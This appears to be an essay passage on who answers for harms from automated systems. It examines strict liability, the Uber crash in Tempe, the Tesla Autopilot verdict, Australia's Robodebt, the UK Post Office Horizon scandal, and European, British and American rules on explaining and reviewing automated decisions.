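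Van Oosterum finds strict liability puzzling because it can apply to a company that has done nothing wrong. Strict liability seems right for the careful hospital, whose patients need money and treatment more than they need a culprit. It is less satisfactory when a company was careless, because the company can pay without being found at fault, and its carelessness can stay hidden.

Someone could also accept responsibility before anything goes wrong. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested in 2015 that a sufficiently senior officer could agree in advance to answer for whatever an autonomous weapon does. In the same year, Volvo's chief executive promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. Such a promise settles who has to answer for a harm and gives that person or company a strong reason to ask questions first. It doesn't by itself make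 them blameworthy for a harm they couldn't have prevented. An officer willing to sign for any weapon at all would be a scapegoat, and the army might lose the scrutiny that a more careful officer would provide.

The philosopher Trystan Goetze, writing on the Blog of the APA, proposes that makers and users should take responsibility afterwards as well. He compares them to parents, who apologise for a child's bad behaviour, repair the damage and try to prevent it from happening again, even if they couldn't have controlled what the child did. On his view, a bank whose program wrongly refuses a loan should explain and correct the decision, and replace the program if nobody can explain it. But a company, unlike a parent, can replace what it is responsible for and usually profits from it, so we can reasonably demand more of it than an apology.

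John Danaher argued in 2022 that a responsibility gap can be welcome. Some choices are tragic because every option sacrifices something important. A doctor with one ventilator and two dying patients may feel guilty for years, whichever patient she saves. Letting a machine choose might spare her that guilt without making the result any worse.

Susienka would object that somebody ought to feel the weight of such a decision. A more practical objection is that companies and governments would benefit from any gap in responsibility they could create, so they might describe ordinary carelessness as tragedy. Danaher's argument is therefore safest where people have already chosen the rule in public, such as how to allocate ventilators, and the machine only spares individual doctors from applying it.

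### The crash in Tempe

At 9.58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and an operator sat behind the wheel to supervise. Federal accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

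| Seconds before impact | How the system classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately standing still and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
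| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the system planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the system suppressed braking for a second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. It also discarded its record of an object's earlier positions whenever it reclassified the object. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, each of which might be standing still or following the lane.

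Uber had introduced the one-second suppression of braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. During that second, the system was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't alert her. If the system then calculated that it could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limits, it wouldn't brake hard to make the collision less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking while Uber's system was driving.

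At 3.9 seconds before the impact, the car was about 243 feet away. A rough calculation suggests it could have stopped in about 140 feet, even within Uber's limits on how hard and suddenly it could brake. The system had detected Herzberg in time but had not identified that she was crossing.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked afterwards. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

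The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. They also found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively and doing too little about complacency. Uber had gone from two operators per car to one, and it rarely checked the video recordings of the remaining operator. The investigators listed two other contributing factors: Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk with drugs in her blood that can impair judgement.

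Van Oosterum thinks Uber was arguably responsible too, because a company testing cars should expect people to cross in the wrong place. In a survey he cites, about 78% of Americans admitted doing so. The argument is strong and doesn't depend on predicting what the software would do that night. Uber knew its system was unfinished and would make mistakes, which is why it employed operators.

The NTSB doesn't assign blame, and American law keeps its reports out of civil claims for damages. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. In 2019, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. They later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

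### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest person working with it can take the blame, even if she barely controlled it. This protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. Elish called this person a moral crumple zone, after the front of a car, which crumples in a crash so that the people inside don't absorb the force.

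The outcome in Tempe fits this description quite well. Many people's decisions contributed to Herzberg's death, including those to suppress braking and to remove the second operator, but only the remaining operator faced a criminal charge. Uber had assigned her to watch a machine that usually works, a task that people are known to do badly.

But the idea doesn't show that the operator was blameless. She could have braked at any moment, and the investigators ruled out fatigue, intoxication and inadequate knowledge of the system as factors. The description would fit better if she had been watching the road and the system, after steering well, had swerved with 0.2 seconds' warning. The Tempe case seems unfair because only the operator faced criminal punishment. Punishing her did nothing to correct Uber's decisions, although after the crash the company changed its software, brought back a second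 operator and started monitoring operators in real time.

Avoiding a moral crumple zone requires asking what the person nearest the failure could realistically have done, and who set up their job. A company that could have made supervision easier shouldn't escape responsibility just because its supervisor failed.

### Dividing the blame in Florida

Benavides v. Tesla shows that a court can blame both the driver and the company. In April 2019 a driver in the Florida Keys was using Tesla's Autopilot when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It ordered Tesla to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*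 (2026), a Chinese report that relays the American site Electrek.

There was no real responsibility gap in this case. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so the driver was still responsible for driving, and the jury assigned most of the fault to others than Tesla. The remaining question was whether Tesla had helped to cause the driver's carelessness. Curley (2026) reports in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict* that the family and the boyfriend argue that the driver was misled about Autopilot's safety and that the car had defects. Their argument is close to the negligence reply, because it concerns what Tesla should have done about a foreseeable risk.

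Tesla has appealed, and on 9 November 2026 it was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the crash was caused by the driver's recklessness and not by a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The association's argument is weaker because a system that steers for long periods makes it easier for drivers to stop watching the road, so its maker has some responsibility for how it guards against that.

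The size of the punitive award is harder to judge. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to cancel the verdict, or at least limit the punitive award to three times the compensation. If the court applied that limit to Tesla's $43 million in compensation, the punitive award would fall from $200 million to about $129 million. The attorneys general say that excessive awards discourage useful innovation. A lawyers' association replies that such awards encourage companies to make safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

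Tesla's total bill is nearly six times its share of the compensation. That would give Tesla about the right incentive if only one in six people with an equally good claim won. If nearly all of them won, compensation alone would make Tesla bear the cost of the harm, and a large extra award might deter it from selling a feature that does more good than harm. Nobody in the dispute seems to know what proportion of these people win.

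### Deciding who answers before a crash

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out in advance who is responsible. A company that wants the government to authorise a car as self-driving must take responsibility for how the car drives. While the system is driving, the person behind the wheel is immune from prosecution for offences such as speeding or dangerous driving, but must still insure the car and take over when alerted. If no one fills that role, a licensed operator has its own duties. Regulators can fine a company or withdraw its authorisation, and the Act makes it a crime for a company to give them false safety information.

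Under an earlier British law, from 2018, if an automated car causes a crash while driving itself, its insurer normally compensates the victim without anyone having to prove that the driver was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Britain has therefore combined responsibility accepted in advance with something close to strict liability.

These rules could still create a moral crumple zone when the car hands control back. In the simulator study by Eriksson and Stanton, some people took more than 20 seconds to resume driving. If a car gave much less warning, the law might make its occupant responsible again before they were ready. The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027. In 2025 it announced that companies could run small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, so some of these vehicles may be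 on the road before all the rules are in force.

In the United States, federal regulators set vehicle safety standards and oversee recalls, but state law decides most liability questions. States differ in how they handle traffic offences. Texas treats the owner of an automated driving system as the operator when its car breaks a traffic law, whether or not anyone is inside. In California, police had no clear way to ticket a car without a driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo that had made an illegal U-turn, but they could only report the problem to the company.

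A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance, which the company must report to the state's motor vehicle department. The notice's main use is as evidence for restricting or withdrawing a company's permit, which makes it a form of the oversight Kuflik wanted people to keep. It carries no fine of its own, doesn't compensate victims, and doesn't require anyone to show that a particular engineer was careless. Like Uber's recordings of its operators, the notices will prevent accidents only if someone looks at them and acts.

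## What is owed to a person about whom a computer has decided?

A hospital that buys a program to read scans can test it first and stop using it later. Its patients usually have no say in either decision, and a benefit claimant may not know that a computer calculates her payments. Moor's questions are mainly for people choosing whether to rely on a computer. A program can be competent and serve people's goals better than an official would, and still make serious mistakes about people who never chose to rely on it.

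### What an organisation might owe

An organisation might owe a person notice that a computer is deciding about them, reasons for the decision, a chance to contest it, review by a human, and a remedy if it was wrong. It can provide some of these without the others. For example, a bank may explain a refusal but decline to reconsider it, and a benefits office may allow an appeal without giving reasons for its decision.

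Notice that a computer made the decision is easy to give, and people often need it before they can use any of the other protections. Someone who gets a refusal signed by an official will assume that the official considered her case, so she won't think to ask what data a program used.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on people's interest in "informed self-advocacy". As van Oosterum describes her view, people need to be able to navigate systems of rules and get mistakes corrected. A prisoner who hears only that the computer refused him parole can't tell whether to correct his record or change his behaviour. The case for putting accuracy before explanation is weaker for parole decisions than for medicine, because a prisoner can't find another parole board, while a patient can usually refuse treatment or see another doctor.

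A decision can be explained to the person it affects without describing how the program works. In *AI Must Explain Itself*, Rigillo imagines a loan applicant who learns that she would have got the loan if she had earned $1,000 a month instead of $750. This is a counterfactual explanation, which identifies a small change that would have altered the result. If she does earn $1,000, she knows that the bank has the wrong figure. If she doesn't, she can ask what else would help, which in Rigillo's example is paying off her two existing loans. But without audits, she can't easily tell whether such an explanation is accurate or hides a bias.

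A chance to contest the decision matters because the person affected often has information the computer lacks. But an organisation that offers this chance still needs evidence for its claim. It shouldn't tell someone she owes money and then treat her failure to disprove the debt as proof.

The argument for having a person review a computer's decision is that a program can consider only the kinds of information its designers planned for. An official may realise that a claimant's circumstances don't fit the form. A second program might be better than an official at finding arithmetical mistakes, but someone still needs the authority to decide that a rule is producing the wrong result, and needs to answer for that decision.

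Repair can mean refunding money, correcting records and compensating people for other losses. When a computer applies one faulty rule to everyone, a successful complaint is evidence that people who didn't complain were wronged too, so the organisation should look for them.

Human officials often fail to provide any of this. They lose files, give reasons that had nothing to do with their decision, and ignore letters. Van Oosterum reports the objection that demanding explanations only from computers is a double standard. That objection is a good argument for demanding better from officials, but it doesn't excuse an organisation that uses a computer. Automation also lets an organisation make many more decisions without hiring more people to correct the mistakes.

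These protections take time and money, so it makes sense to require more of them when more is at stake. According to Rigillo, Canada's directive on automated decisions allowed the government to decide without direct human involvement only when the effects on people would be moderate at most.

### Robodebt: an average used as evidence

In 2015 the Australian government began using an automated system to look for people who had received too much in benefits. The public called it Robodebt. It started with 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 such files for each year.

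The system compared the income people had declared with what their employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the person had to go online and explain. If she didn't respond or couldn't explain the difference, the system divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then calculated how much benefit she should have received, assuming she had earned that average every fortnight.

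But entitlement depended on what people earned in each fortnight. Suppose a student claims benefits for the first half of the year while earning nothing, then gets a job and earns $26,000 in the second half. Suppose also, for simplicity, that claimants lose 50 cents of benefit for every dollar they earn above $200 a fortnight.

| | First 13 fortnights, on benefits | Last 13 fortnights, working |
| --- | --- | --- |
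| Actual earnings per fortnight | $0 | $2,000 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Apparent overpayment per fortnight | $400 | None, because she claimed nothing |

The system would calculate that she owed $5,200, and could add a 10% penalty, although she had reported her income correctly and owed nothing. It often averaged income over the employment dates the employer had given, which would have avoided this mistake if the dates were right, but they might not be. Students were especially likely to suffer from averaging because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide, according to Austaxpolicy.

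Officials had used averages before, but in limited circumstances and often with the claimant's agreement. They had also used their legal powers to get information from employers. Under Robodebt, the people accused had to get that information themselves, and they might need payslips from five years earlier that nobody had told them to keep. The department could take the money from their current benefits or tax refunds, and it sent debt collectors after former claimants who didn't respond.

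Asking Moor's first question, about the nature of the computer's competence, would have exposed the problem. The system could divide a year's income by 26, but this didn't make it competent to determine what someone had earned in a particular fortnight. The pilot's results suggested that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, but managers concentrated on the number of reviews completed and the expected savings.

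Moor's second question was why using the computer would serve people's goals better. The government's reason was that the system would save money. But income support exists to help people when they have little or no income, and the system treated many recipients as though they had been earning while they were receiving it. The savings also depended on collecting debts that the government had no right to collect.

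Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that ministers approved didn't mention averaging and claimed that officials would assess income as before. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, looked into the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal and another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It found no corrupt conduct by four other people. The Commission didn't refer either of the two officials for prosecution because too little of the evidence was admissible in a criminal court.

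The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. By then it had unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The government later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled the remaining debts. The inquiry learned that some people had died by suicide after being alleged to owe debts, and that the departments had not substantially reviewed the scheme in response.

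Redress continues. People affected received about $112 million in 2022, and the Federal Court approved a further $475 million on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Garbutt-Young, in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share it, which comes to an average of $3,800 each. Those who chose a fixed payment should receive it by March 2027, but payments based on individual assessments won't start until mid-2028. People who didn't register by May 2026 get nothing from the new settlement. The deadline makes the money easier to divide, but it again requires people to respond to a government notice to get what they are due.

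People could see what was wrong with Robodebt without understanding neural networks. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine their rules and algorithms. It also recommended that officials stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows them to continue. Without that pause, a department can take money a person needs for rent before she wins her appeal.

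### Horizon: accounts treated as proof

The UK Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon in 1999. It calculated how much money each branch should have, and the sub-postmasters who ran the branches had to account for any shortfall. If a fault made Horizon record a £2,000 delivery of cash twice, for example, the branch would appear to be missing £2,000 that had never existed.

The Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters over such shortfalls. More than 700 were convicted between 2000 and 2015, according to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*. A change in the law helped the prosecutors. Previously, anyone using a computer's record as evidence in a criminal court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and from 2000 courts presumed that a computer had worked correctly unless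 there was evidence that it hadn't.

The Law Commission, which advises the government on legal reform, had recommended the repeal, and the Post Office had also argued for it. Critics say the Commission wrongly assumed that most computer errors are either obvious to the operator or the operator's own fault.

In theory, a sub-postmaster could overcome the presumption by producing evidence of a fault. But the Post Office had that evidence, and it didn't disclose known bugs that operators couldn't see. A sub-postmaster could therefore contest the charge in court but lacked the evidence she needed to win.

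The presumption would be risky even for very reliable software. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week and the software wrongly reports a large shortfall once in every 10,000 balances. There are 520,000 balances a year, so it reports 52 false shortfalls. If theft causes another 52, half of the sub-postmasters with a reported shortfall are innocent. A court that knows only that the computer usually works can't tell whether a particular defendant is one of them.

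Answering Moor's first question should have required evidence of how often a reported shortfall meant that money was missing, but the presumption let prosecutors do without it. On his second question, there were probably good reasons to use a computer to keep accounts for thousands of branches, but they didn't justify using those accounts as proof of theft, when a mistake could put an innocent person in prison.

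In 2019, sub-postmasters proved in a group lawsuit that Horizon was unreliable. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. Courts began overturning convictions, and in 2024 Parliament passed a law to quash most of the rest. But redress hasn't reached everyone. In July 2026, Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* reported delays in reviewing about 100 prosecutions that the Department for Work and Pensions had brought with the Post Office's support.

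Reform of the presumption has been slow. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* announced a call for evidence on whether to change it. After that consultation, Solicitors Journal was still calling for urgent reform. The ministry worries that prosecutors would need much longer to prepare cases if they had to prove that every device worked, and it suggests treating text messages differently from records that software generates. That distinction seems sensible. A court could also require whoever relies on software-generated records to disclose known faults, error reports and who could alter the data. The ministry points out that no change to the presumption can stop someone from misleading a court, but prosecutors would gain less by staying silent if they had to produce evidence of reliability.

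### European law, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated means if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing someone credit. An organisation can still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

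The word "solely" leaves a loophole. A credit agency can say that it only calculates a score and the bank decides, while the bank can say that an employee made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and SCHUFA wouldn't explain in detail how it had calculated the score. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been unable to get an explanation from either company, because the bank didn't know how the score worked and the agency claimed not to have decided anything.

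The ruling fits Moor's broad sense of a decision, which includes the evaluation. It doesn't make every score a decision, because a bank might give a score little weight. An applicant will often struggle to find out how much weight the bank gave their score.

In 2025 the same court considered what explanation people should get. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she couldn't afford it. The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result from her data. Giving her a complex formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. This is close to Rigillo's loan example. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret,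 it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person should see.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can supervise them effectively. Supervisors must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for their own tendency to over-rely on it, disregard its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to appoint supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. The organisations must also tell people when such a system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

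Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply when a person made the final decision using the system's output.

Companies had until August 2026 to meet most of the high-risk duties, but in July 2026 the EU postponed the deadline to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The GDPR applies in the meantime, but it protects people less when an official makes the final decision and the computer's advice has only some influence.

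### Changes in the United States and Britain

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 22, so protection depends partly on where people live. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules for businesses that use automated technology to make significant decisions about jobs, housing, credit, education or health care. From January 2027, these businesses must tell people beforehand, explain on request how they used the technology, and in many cases let people opt out. A business does not have to offer some opt-outs if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision.

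The rules also require that the human involved know how to interpret the output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee who approves whatever appears on the screen doesn't qualify. The same problem arises with California's law of September 2026 on firing decisions made by AI alone, since a manager could sign a dismissal without looking at the worker's case.

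Colorado's legislature passed a broader law in 2024 that included a right to reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal to a person where feasible. Businesses objected to the cost, and in 2025 legislators postponed the law's start.

Britain kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but relaxed it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations may now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement in many more situations, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene. The change makes it easier to use a competent program, but it also relies more on people to notice a mistake and object, which many victims of Robodebt couldn't do.

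### Does review by a person change anything?

Michigan provides evidence that review can change outcomes. From 2013 to 2015, the state's unemployment agency used software that accused claimants of fraud. The agency later reviewed the cases and found that about 85% of some 40,000 accusations made by the computer alone were wrong. Among about 22,600 cases with some human involvement, 44% were wrong. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so we can't credit the whole difference to the staff. Nearly 10,000 of the accusations with human involvement were still wrong.

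The later review was much more effective, but it came after the agency had demanded money from people who owed nothing. A reviewer can also do better than someone who supervises a program as it runs, because the person affected may bring evidence the program never had. A payslip showing that a student earned nothing in March settles the matter even if the reviewer is no better than the computer at assessing claims in general.

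But few people ask for a review. In 2023, private insurers in the American Medicare Advantage programme refused about 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients and doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 82% of the ones they reconsidered, according to the health research organisation KFF. People made many of the original decisions, so these figures don't measure computer error. They do show that a right of appeal can help most of those who use it while leaving most refusals unreviewed. If only a tenth of the 2.8 million unappealed refusals were wrong, the insurers left almost as many mistakes in place as they corrected.

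If reviewers reverse only 2% of decisions, the program may be very accurate, or the reviewers may be approving whatever it produced. An organisation can find out which by asking independent reviewers to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the program's answers. The sample should include decisions that nobody appealed, because people who are ill, frightened or unable to find old records may be the least likely to appeal.

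Successful appeals can also leave a bad rule in place. From 2017, some members of the tribunal that heard Robodebt appeals ruled that an average alone couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted the rulings in those cases but kept using averages for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish its first-instance decisions, so other claimants and their lawyers couldn't easily learn about the rulings. The royal commission recommended publishing important first-instance social security decisions and bringing them to the attention of senior officials, who can change the rule.
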